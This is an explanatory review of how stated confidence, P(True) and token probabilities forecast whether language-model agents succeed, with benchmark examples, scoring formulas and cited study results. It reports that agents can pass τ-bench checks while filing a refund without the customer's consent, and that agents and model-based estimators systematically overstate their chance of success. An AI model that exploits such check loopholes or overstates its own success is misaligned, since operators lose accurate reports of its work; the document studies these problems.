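# Stated confidence, token probability and entropy as forecasts of whether a language-model agent will succeed

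## What an agent's confidence is supposed to forecast, and how forecasts are scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over several steps. At each step the model generates text, part of which takes effect as an action (a database query, a command, a message to a customer), and the result goes back into the model's input before the next step. Companies use such agents for software repairs, customer requests and web research, often without the time to check every result. An operator deciding whether to accept a result, stop an attempt or call in a person needs an estimate of that particular attempt's chance of success. The agent's average success rate is of little use, as King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues point out in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), because it is the same for good and bad attempts.

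Researchers try to estimate an agent's chance of success from the model itself. Stated confidence is a probability or a grade of certainty that the model writes out. Token probability is the probability the model gave to a token (a word or part of a word) it generated. Token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

These signals predate agents and come from work on single questions with single answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question and then asked them whether the answer was true. The probability a model gives to the token "True" is its P(True), which separated right answers from wrong ones better in larger models. They also trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the model would get it right, and called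 this probability P(IK), for "I know". They acknowledge in a footnote that the classifier might only be learning how hard a question is in general, which is a greater concern for agents.

A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) studied chat models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, many of which did not provide token probabilities. They estimated these by sampling ten answers per question, and compared the estimates with probabilities the models stated in words or numbers. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.140 for the sampled estimate and 0.068 for a plainly stated number. In all of this work, the only thing to forecast was whether the answer was right, but an agent's attempt at a task offers more than one thing to forecast.

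### The agent loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents, with a second language model playing the customer. In a simplified version of one of its retail tasks, a customer, Mei Davis, writes that she wants to return a water bottle for a refund. The agent looks up her account with a tool call, which is a request to outside software. A second tool call fetches her order, which lists the bottle at 54.04 dollars. The agent tells her that it will refund 54.04 dollars to her credit card and asks whether she agrees. She does, and the agent files the return with a third tool call, whose arguments are the order number, the item number and the card. The agent confirms the return in a last message, and the customer ends the conversation.

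The whole attempt is a run, which papers often call a trajectory or rollout. This run has five steps, three with a tool call and two with a message. A step includes the text the model generates, the action inside that text, and the reply from the environment, which here is either the shop's software or the customer. The completion is everything the model generates in one step. In the fourth step, that might be three sentences of reasoning about the shop's return policy, followed by the call that files the return. The action span is the call alone, a few dozen tokens that include the order and item numbers.

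The distinction matters because a probability averaged over the whole completion mostly reflects the reasoning, while the refund depends on the numbers in the call. It also affected the experiments in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), where the agents wrote their actions as ordinary text because a model that calls tools through its provider's own interface may not return comparable probabilities for the tokens of the call.

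The request is *q*, the action at step *t* is *aₜ*, and the reply to that action is *oₜ*. The history after step *t* is *hₜ* = (*q*, *a₁*, *o₁*, …, *aₜ*, *oₜ*), and the full record of a run with *T* steps is *τ* = *h_T*. The agent sees only what its tool calls return, not the whole database, so part of what decides the outcome is hidden from it.

Task success is recorded as *Y* = 1 if the agent succeeds and *Y* = 0 if it fails. Yao and colleagues compute it by multiplying the results of two checks. The first tests whether the final database matches the only outcome that the customer's wishes and the shop's policy allow. The second tests whether the agent's messages contain required facts, such as an amount of money. Neither check restricts the course of the dialogue or what the agent looks up, so an agent can pass even if it files a return without asking the customer first, which the policy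 forbids. They therefore warn that a pass might be a necessary but not a sufficient condition for a good run. A test of confidence on such data measures how well a signal forecasts whether the agent will pass these checks, which is not quite the same as whether it will do good work.

Some failures also have little to do with the agent. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Yao and colleagues' test, reports a critical error rate for the simulated customer of 12% in the older retail tasks and 6% in its own telecom tasks. An agent's tokens can carry little information about a mistake the customer has yet to make.

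Six benchmarks recur in the research on agent confidence, and they differ in what a run has to achieve.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | When a run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Serves a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telecom company; telecom customers have tools of their own | The final state passes the task's checks, and the customer has any information the task requires |
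| BFCL (Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard) | Turns requests into function calls, singly or over several turns | The calls, or the state they leave behind, match a reference |
| BrowseComp | Searches the web for a fact that is hard to find | The short final answer matches the reference answer |
| ALFWorld | Does household chores in a simulated home described in text | The home reaches the goal state |
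| InterCode | Writes Bash, SQL or Python, runs it and reads the output | The result matches a reference |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs a reported fault in a real Python project | The project's tests pass |

### Three targets

A confidence score taken from an agent's run can be a forecast of any of three events, and papers tend to use the word "confidence" for all three.

An agent's confidence may forecast whether the current step is right, for example whether it was right to fetch this order. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines *Yₜ* = 1 when step *t* reaches its local goal. A confidence score for that step should match the probability that *Yₜ* = 1.

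An agent's confidence may forecast whether the run will succeed given everything that has happened so far, a probability written P(*Y* = 1 | *hₜ*). Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, has the agent write this probability beside every action. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes a similar procedure for software repairs, in which the model estimates after each tool call the chance that it will succeed within its budget of 70 calls.

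A score can also apply to a finished run. King and colleagues estimate P(*Y* = 1 | *τ*), the probability that the agent accomplished its task, from the complete record. By then the outcome is fixed, and the only uncertainty is whether the work is right. During the run, it is also uncertain what the customer will say, what the tools will return and which actions the model will sample next.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) combines the last two targets in one formula. It extends P(IK) to P(IS), "probability that I succeed", conditioned on whatever information the estimator has, which may be the task alone, a partial run, or a finished piece of work. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. An estimator that had seen only the task and the existing code gave 45%, and named as the main risk that the agent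 would not know the exact internal key for the setting. An estimator that had seen the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Both estimates concerned the same piece of work, so a comparison of methods that mixed the two kinds of estimate would partly measure differences in what the estimators had been able to read.

Of the three targets, step correctness is the hardest to define. Hathidara objects that long tasks have many valid paths, so several actions may be correct at the same step and there is no single reference to compare with. The agent in the refund example could have found the account by e-mail address instead of by name, or asked for consent before it fetched the order. Lin and colleagues add that whether a step reached its goal may depend on what happens later. If the agent fetches the wrong order, sees that it contains no water bottle and fetches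 another, the first call could be judged an error or a reasonable way of finding the right order, and the final database would be the same in either case.

The outcomes of individual steps also do not determine whether the run succeeds. Some formal results assume that a run succeeds exactly when every step does, *Y* = *Y₁* × *Y₂* × … × *Y_T*. Lin and colleagues, who use this assumption for part of their analysis, note that it fails for any agent that retries a failed call or changes its plan. A run can also fail when every call is correct on its own, for instance because no message mentions the amount of the refund.

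Step correctness still makes sense in some cases. Filing a return for the wrong item is an error under any interpretation, and when a BFCL item asks for a single function call, that step is the whole task. For longer runs, the eventual outcome is the better label because the benchmark supplies it and nobody has to decide what each step should have been.

### Calibration and ranking

Forecasts of a yes-or-no outcome can be good in two separate ways. They are well calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the runs given a forecast of 80% succeed. They rank well when successful runs receive higher scores than failed ones, which some papers call discrimination. In the formulas below, *cᵢ* is the confidence in run *i*, *Yᵢ* its outcome and *n* the number of runs.

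The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random successful run scores above a random failed one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(*cᵢ* > *cⱼ* | *Yᵢ* = 1, *Yⱼ* = 0) + ½ P(*cᵢ* = *cⱼ* | *Yᵢ* = 1, *Yⱼ* = 0)

Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the failures tend to score higher.

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the runs into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps:

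ECE = Σₘ (*nₘ* / *n*) × | success rate in bin *m* − mean confidence in bin *m* |

Here *nₘ* is the number of runs in bin *m*. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*cᵢ* − *Yᵢ*)²

Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score, which apply only to scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy is not on that scale, so Tian and colleagues report neither measure for it. AUROC requires only that scores can be ranked, so it is the only one of these measures that can compare all the signals.

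An agent might have confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 on five runs and succeed only on the first two. Pairing each success with each failure gives six pairs. The success has the higher confidence in five pairs and ties in the sixth, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.917. Average confidence is 0.88 and the success rate is 0.40, so the ECE with a single bin is 0.48. The squared errors are 0.0025, 0.01, 0.81, 0.7225 and 0.64, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.437.

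A forecaster who says 0.40 for every run does better on two of the three measures. The third row of the table shows the original scores with 0.48 subtracted from each.

| Forecast for the five runs | AUROC | ECE (one bin) | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.917 | 0.48 | 0.437 |
| 0.40 for every run | 0.5 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.47, 0.42, 0.42, 0.37, 0.32 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.207 |

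A signal can therefore rank runs well but be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Poor ranking is the more serious fault. Anyone who knows the outcomes of enough earlier runs can correct a signal that is uniformly too high by subtracting the excess, but no adjustment can make a signal that gives every run the same confidence distinguish between runs. Which property an operator needs also depends on the use. Sending the least confident tenth of runs to a reviewer requires only good ranking, while a rule that issues refunds above 95% confidence requires confidence levels that match actual success rates.

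The Brier score mixes the two properties, so it is easy to misread. Kadavath and colleagues give 0.25 as its chance level, which is right for a forecast of 50%. But a constant forecast equal to the success rate *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.09 on a benchmark where agents succeed 10% of the time. A low Brier score on a very hard or very easy benchmark may therefore reflect only the success rate.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With one bin for each distinct confidence value, the five runs above have an ECE of 0.50 instead of 0.48, because the run at 0.95 was slightly underconfident and no longer offsets the others. Lin and colleagues warn that binning choices can change which method scores best. King and colleagues use ten bins with about equal numbers of runs, while Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Lin and colleagues also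 want agents to be calibrated at each checkpoint of a run separately, since early and late errors can cancel when pooled.

AUROC depends on which runs are compared. In Yao and colleagues' retail tasks, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in about 61% of runs, but its chance of solving the same task in eight out of eight runs was only about 25%. That second figure would be 61% if the task alone determined the outcome, and 2% if every run had the same 61% chance regardless of the task. Success therefore depends on both the task and the attempt, and a score can rank runs well just by being higher on easy tasks. Within-task AUROC removes that advantage by comparing only successful and failed runs of the same task. AUROC estimates are also imprecise when the sample is small. Kaddour and colleagues tested 100 tasks, and their AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before a run starts has a 95%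 interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so the forecasts could be anywhere from no better than guessing to useful.

King and colleagues (October 2026) found that forecasts can be fairly well calibrated and still fail to rank successful runs above failed ones. They scored 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified by agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3. Because token probabilities are unavailable for many closed models, they used a separate open-weight model, Qwen-3.8 27B, to compute how probable each agent's final action was. These token-based forecasts had a low ECE of 0.10, but their AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance. When they asked the same Qwen model for the probability that the agent had succeeded, the ECE was worse, at 0.18, but the AUROC rose to 0.66. The token-based forecasts had the lower ECE because they clustered around 0.69, close to the actual success rate of 0.73. The two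 methods had similar Brier scores (0.21 and 0.22), and a constant forecast of 0.73 would have done better than either, at about 0.20.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports a starker case for an agent that was built on the small open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and solved 22.5% of a set of Bash tasks. A recalibrated token log-probability had a near-perfect ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482. Its Brier score was 0.175, almost exactly what a constant forecast of 22.5% would get.

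## Confidence the agent states in words or numbers

Stated confidence is the easiest of the signals to obtain. Because it is ordinary text, an operator can ask for it even when the model's provider hides token probabilities, and asking adds only a sentence or two to the prompt. Interpreting the answer is harder, because it changes with when the operator asks and what is in the model's context.

### Ways of asking

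Forecasts can be collected at every step in two slightly different ways. Hathidara's agent writes its probability in the same completion as the action, before it has seen what the action returns. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the model is asked in a separate message after each tool call, once it has read the tool's output. Its confidence at step 12 is therefore based on one more observation than that of Hathidara's agent at the same step.

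Asking a model for its confidence before the task starts needs more care, because a model that reasons at length before it replies may solve the problem first. To prevent this, the same study switched off the models' hidden reasoning when it collected advance forecasts on 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem and warned that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model was still overconfident, although most did better than chance at giving higher confidence to the problems they could solve.

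Other researchers ask for a confidence rating after the agent has finished its work. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) has a web-searching agent add one line to its final answer, rating how sure it is that the answer is correct with a whole number from 0 to 100. The agent's search history is still in its input when it gives this rating. Alternatively, a fresh copy of the model can rate the work, given the task and the result but not the reasoning that led to it.

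An agent can also state its confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale of ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering ten percentage points. Taking the middle of each range turns "No chance" into 0.05 and "Almost certain" into 0.95.

Some prompts ask for a verdict together with a confidence in that verdict, and these answers need converting. Suppose a reviewer has to say whether the agent completed its task and replies "No, 0.9". The 0.9 is its confidence that the agent failed, so the forecast of success is 0.1. With *c* for the stated confidence, the rule is:

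P(success) = *c* if the verdict is "Yes", and 1 − *c* if the verdict is "No"

If a researcher doesn't subtract the confidence in a "No" verdict from 1, the runs that the reviewer rejected most firmly get some of the highest scores. A failed run with "No, 0.9" would rank above a successful run with "Yes, 0.8", whereas the converted scores of 0.1 and 0.8 put them in the right order. The format is also ambiguous, because a model that writes "No, 0.1" may mean that it doubts its verdict or that success has a 10% chance. Asking directly for the probability of success avoids the problem.

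A program also has to be able to find the number in the reply. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single questions, with several wordings of each prompt. Under one wording, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of its replies on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative. It did far better under most other wordings. Discarding unreadable replies may leave a sample that differs from the full set of runs, so researchers should report the share of readable replies with any calibration figure.

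### P(True) and weighted digits

Two hybrid methods ask for confidence in words but take the score from token probabilities. In one of them, P(True), the prompt contains the task and the finished work and permits only "True" or "False" as an answer. The score is the probability the model gives to "True", so it distinguishes a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.99, even though the model would usually write the same word in both cases.

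Some probability usually goes to tokens other than "True" and "False", such as the first word of an explanation. If "True" has probability 0.55 and "False" has 0.20, the raw score for "True" is 0.55, but its share of the probability on the two permitted answers is 0.55 / 0.75, or 0.73. Papers do not always report which version they use. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that, for the answer letters of multiple-choice questions and similar labels, switching between the two versions changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. A change of that size can reverse a comparison between methods.

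The other hybrid starts from a percentage that the model writes out. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, observed that models state very few distinct values. Qwen3-32B used only eight on the whole of SST-2, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. An operator who wants to set a threshold then has few places to put it. Their remedy replaces each digit with its average, weighted by the probabilities the model gave to all ten possible digits at that position:

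confidence = Σ 10*d* × P(tens digit = *d*) + Σ *d* × P(units digit = *d*), with *d* running from 0 to 9

Suppose the model states a confidence of 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.1, which contributes 54 + 24 + 7 = 85. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2, which contributes 4. The weighted confidence is therefore 89. This is an approximation, because the model computed the units-digit probabilities after it had already written a 9. An exact value would require running the model again for every other possible tens digit.

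On four text-classification datasets, digit weighting raised the number of distinct confidence values from 8–12 to 630–2,227. To reach 98% accuracy on SST-2, an operator would have to leave the least confident 39.7% of cases unclassified with the plain percentages, but 28.1% with the weighted ones. Average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and calibration error did not change, so digit weighting mainly allows finer thresholds. Like P(True), it also needs token probabilities, so it loses the main practical advantage of having the model state its confidence.

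### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

Kaddour and colleagues (February 2026) made the most direct comparison of when to ask for a confidence estimate. They ran agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where software repairs change 107 lines across four files on average. A second agent, built on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run or change anything. The agent that did the work never rated itself within its own conversation, so the experiment measures how well a model forecasts the success of a separate agent built on the same model.

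The estimator gave forecasts before, during and after the run. Two prompts were used for the finished patch. One asked for the probability that the patch was correct, and the other told the estimator to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps first. The table shows how many percentage points the average estimate was above the true success rate, and how well the estimates ranked the runs.

| When and how the estimator was asked | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeed) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeed) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeed) |
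|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | +35, AUROC 0.62 | +77, AUROC 0.53 | +37, AUROC 0.64 |
| After the run, ordinary review | +39, AUROC 0.58 | +55, AUROC 0.51 | +34, AUROC 0.55 |
| After the run, bug-finding prompt | +26, AUROC 0.55 | +40, AUROC 0.57 | +20, AUROC 0.64 |

Every average estimate was higher than the actual success rate. In the ordinary review, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% success for agents that succeeded 22% of the time. Its estimates before the run averaged 99%, which left almost no room to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Across all models and methods, overconfidence was more common than underconfidence, with 62% of the estimates for failed runs at 70% or higher and only 11% of the estimates for successful runs below 30%.

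This gap may arise partly because the tasks are hard. Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar gap on single questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult ten-option exam. Their five main models answered 16% to 29% of the questions correctly, and stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as token probability. Stating 90% confidence by default produces a large error only on tasks that the model often gets wrong, and agent benchmarks tend to consist of such tasks.

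The bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence for all three models. In one task, the agent had to make a book identifier available in the output of a library catalogue, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the patch 25%. The bug-finding review took about 23 steps and cost about 0.52 dollars per patch, compared with 13 steps and 0.23 dollars for the ordinary review.

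When most runs fail, lower estimates are closer to the truth even if they reflect no new information about the patch. Kaddour and colleagues checked whether the bug-finding prompt lowered confidence more for bad patches than for good ones. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by nearly the same amount on failed patches (0.12) as on successful ones (0.11), so simply correcting the original estimates would have worked better. Confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones for Gemini 3 Pro (0.18 versus 0.05) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.16 versus 0.08), which suggests that these models detected real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

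The evidence that asking beforehand ranks runs better is weaker than the paper's abstract might suggest. Estimates made before the run had a higher AUROC than the ordinary review for all three models, even though the estimator had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a coherent-looking patch raises the reviewer's confidence and draws its attention away from how hard the task is. But the 95% intervals overlap substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest difference, and its intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 before the run and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The agreement between models adds little, since all three worked on the same 100 tasks. The bug-finding review also matched the advance estimate for Claude and beat it for Gemini. An advance estimate cannot take account of what happens in a particular attempt, so any accuracy it has must come from information about the task and the agent's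 general ability.

Every model's average estimate fell during the run. Claude Opus 4.5's went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below the true success rate. Such a drop is a poor warning of failure, because confidence fell by nearly as much in runs that went on to succeed, and in Claude's case by slightly more. Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating successful runs from failing ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64, and that could be chance because there were only 22 successful runs.

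Asking several models does not easily solve the problem either. Before the run, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the agent would pass, counting an estimate above 50% as a pass, but only 13% of those shared forecasts were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those shared forecasts were correct.

In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini each estimated the chance that their own and each other's patches would succeed. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, which could suggest that it favours its own work. But Gemini's averaged 72% for its own patches and 91% for GPT's. GPT's agents also succeeded more often in the main experiment, so some of its apparent favouritism may be accurate judgement. Estimates were too high in every pairing of judge and patch author.

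### Forecasts revised after every tool call

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025) asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used an outside estimator that read the record. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each model gave estimates after tool calls and again after submitting its repair. Even the first estimate therefore came after the agent's first action, so the paper's only forecasts made strictly in advance are those for the short BigCodeBench problems.

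Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only four of the ten models ranked their runs significantly better after submission than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest at the tasks themselves, became substantially less overconfident during the run. Models that reason before they act forecast no better than the others.

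The Claude Sonnet models differed from the others. Their stated confidence became better at ranking successful runs above failed ones in the early steps, then worse than it had been at the start. Confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail, so the gap between them widened early but narrowed over many steps. For several of these models, the ranking became much better again after they had submitted their edits and were asked whether the edits had resolved the issue. The figures for late steps need some care because the researchers carried an agent's last estimate forward after it finished, so a forecast counted at step 60 may come from a run that ended at step 25.

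The Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, while the estimator built on Claude Opus 4.5 grew less confident as it read more of the record. The two studies used different models and tasks, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. One plausible reason is that the estimator was judging the work from outside, while the Sonnet models were doing it. The estimator's prompt mentioned signs of confusion as something to consider, and a long record of searches and failed tests contains many. A working agent has the same record in its input but is also producing a solution. Whatever the reason, an operator cannot treat falling confidence as a warning without first checking how confidence changes in that set-up's successful runs.

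### Search, code and the decision to retry

What the agent's tools return also affects the confidence it states. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. One answered without tools, another had instructions for using a tool, and the third had been trained with reinforcement learning to use it well. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a program that runs Python code for mathematics. The researchers then averaged the confidence each version stated on the questions that all three got wrong.

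Search raised agents' confidence in wrong answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.86 without tools, 0.91 with instructions to search and 0.97 after training. Running code lowered it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the corresponding averages were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.89. These changes cannot come from the tools having solved the easier questions, because the comparison covers the same wrong answers each time.

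Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools return. A search nearly always returns some text that looks relevant, whether or not it supports the answer, while a faulty program may stop with an error or print an impossible result. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used search only for factual questions and code only for mathematics, so the subject may account for some of the difference. The effect of code is also modest in absolute terms, since a model that states 89% confidence in answers that are all wrong is still badly overconfident. The comparison used only one model, with 3 billion parameters. The researchers then trained agents to state better-calibrated confidence, which is covered later with the other training methods.

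A search agent's stated confidence can help tell its right answers from its wrong ones even when the agent is overconfident. Ou and colleagues tested two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on BrowseComp. Answers with a stated confidence below 70 were almost never right, while accuracy above 95 was more than double the model's overall average. The stated confidence was still far too high. At 90 to 94, the better of the two models was right 53% of the time. An operator who has measured these rates can use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be right.

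BrowseConf uses stated confidence to decide whether the agent should try again. The operator first runs the agent on a separate set of questions and finds the lowest confidence threshold above which the agent's answers are clearly more accurate than average. On a new question, the agent returns its answer if its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise it starts over, up to ten times, and if no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the answer it was most confident in.

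With this rule, gpt-oss-120b raised its accuracy on BrowseComp from 33.8% for a single attempt to 52.1%, using an average of 3.8 attempts per question. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 went from 29.5% to 41.3% with 5.7 attempts, compared with 36.7% for the vote. Telling the agent which answers it had already rejected and asking for a different one helped a little more on this benchmark. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, however, the majority vote did slightly better for DeepSeek-V3.1, though it used nearly three times as many attempts.

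The rule mainly directs extra attempts to the questions that need them, so much of this gain could come from high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones. Another of Ou and colleagues' comparisons is a closer test of whether confidence distinguishes between attempts at the same question. A vote that weights each of ten answers by its stated confidence was right on 52.2% of the BrowseComp questions for gpt-oss-120b, compared with 47.5% for an unweighted vote. A question's difficulty is the same for all ten answers, so the stated confidence must have contained some information about the individual attempts. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the gain was only two points, and on the Chinese questions there was none. At least one of gpt-oss-120b's ten answers was right for 70.3% of the questions, so the weighted vote still often failed to select a correct answer when there was one.

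### Where the stated number comes from

A stated percentage could restate how probable the model found its own words, or it could draw on something else. Researchers have begun to investigate this by examining activations, the intermediate values that a model computes for each token at each layer. So far they have studied only single questions, with no tools and no agent run.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied mainly Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, on trivia questions. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to grade its confidence. At each point the model can use only the text up to that point, so what it computes at the line break cannot depend on the request. If information about confidence is already there, the model must have computed it without being asked.

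They found that it was. When they shifted the activations at the line break along the direction that separates confident from unconfident answers, the stated confidence shifted the same way. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the activations at the line break from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence. The stated confidence for the second question fell, although the question and answer had not changed. They then blocked the position where the model states its confidence from drawing directly on the question and answer. This made almost no difference, which suggests that the model retrieves an assessment it made earlier.

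That assessment reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Even with this extra information, stated confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The two signals overlap only in part, so one may be informative where the other is not.

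Most of these results held for other datasets, for numerical confidence and for a smaller Qwen model. They were less clear in Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before it answers, because information about confidence was spread across its reasoning text. An agent's run contains far more text than that reasoning, as well as tool outputs that the model did not write. Nobody has yet traced where an agent's confidence in a whole run comes from.

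There is also evidence that models act on their confidence. In the abstention study that used the ten-grade scale, Kumaran and colleagues gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option of declining to answer. The probability a model gave its chosen answer in the first round predicted whether it would decline in the second much better than the question's difficulty did. The researchers then changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B directly. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they pushed its activations towards low confidence, and 7.0% when they pushed them towards high confidence.

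This intervention used confidence taken from token probabilities, so it does not show that stated confidence causes anything. To find the direction of the push, the researchers also contrasted questions by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of declining, so the push may partly have been towards or away from declining. The evidence for stated confidence is a correlation: in all four models, it helped predict which questions the model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probability. It was less accurate than token probability at predicting which answers were right.

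A model only loosely follows instructions to act on a particular level of confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, it declined more often as the threshold rose, but far more often than the instruction required. For answers with a calibrated confidence of 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%. An operator who wants an agent to stop below 80% would do better to collect its confidence as a number and apply the threshold in ordinary software.

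*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* comes closer to an agent's situation, although each task in this experiment was still a single programming problem. Models received nine job offers in a row, earning a dollar for each correct solution and losing a dollar for each wrong one, and they learned the result of every job they accepted. They were unable to solve half the jobs. Nearly all decisions were consistent with accepting a job when the model's stated probability of success was above some threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the offers and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many as before and roughly broke even. However, the prompt required models to write the probability just before the decision, on the same line, which may explain some of the consistency between them.

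## Token probability, over the whole completion and over the action alone

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so an operator who runs the model, or whose provider returns these probabilities, can use them without extra model calls. Using them also avoids the problem of how to word a question about confidence. The operator still has to decide which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities, and both decisions can change the score considerably.

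### From token probabilities to a score

Suppose a piece of text has *L* tokens, and *pⱼ* is the probability the model gave to token *j* after reading everything before it. The product of these probabilities is the sequence probability (SP), the chance that the model would write exactly this text:

SP = *p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_L*

Since nearly every factor is below 1, a long text gets a low score even if the model was almost sure of each token. Length-normalised sequence probability (LNSP) corrects for this by taking the geometric mean:

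LNSP = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_L*)^(1/*L*)

Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the inverse of that mean:

Perplexity = 1 / LNSP = exp(−(1/*L*) Σⱼ ln *pⱼ*)

A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. LNSP, average log-probability and reversed perplexity rank texts in the same order, so they have the same AUROC. A simple alternative to averaging is the probability of the least likely token, min *pⱼ*.

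Suppose the agent in the earlier refund example files the return with a call of four tokens, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97. (A real call would have a few dozen tokens.) The third token is the item number, so the choice of item is the least certain part of the call. Before the call, the agent may have written 40 tokens of reasoning, each with a probability of 0.90. The table shows the scores with and without the reasoning, and what they would be if the item number also had a high probability.

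| Tokens scored | Product | Geometric mean | Perplexity | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action alone, item number at 0.60 | 0.565 | 0.867 | 1.15 | 0.60 |
| Action alone, item number at 0.99 | 0.932 | 0.982 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reasoning and action, item number at 0.60 | 0.008 | 0.897 | 1.11 | 0.60 |
| Reasoning and action, item number at 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.907 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Adding the reasoning lowers the product from 0.565 to 0.008, although the call has not changed. The geometric mean rises from 0.867 to 0.897, because the reasoning tokens have a higher average probability than the call's tokens and outnumber them ten to one. Removing the doubt about the item number raises the geometric mean of the call alone by 0.116, but that of the whole completion by only 0.010.

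The minimum still comes from the item number, but only because every reasoning token in the example has a probability of 0.90. Real reasoning has many points where a model could continue in several equally good ways. A single token at 0.20, perhaps the first word of a sentence, would become the minimum, and the item number's 0.60 would no longer affect it.

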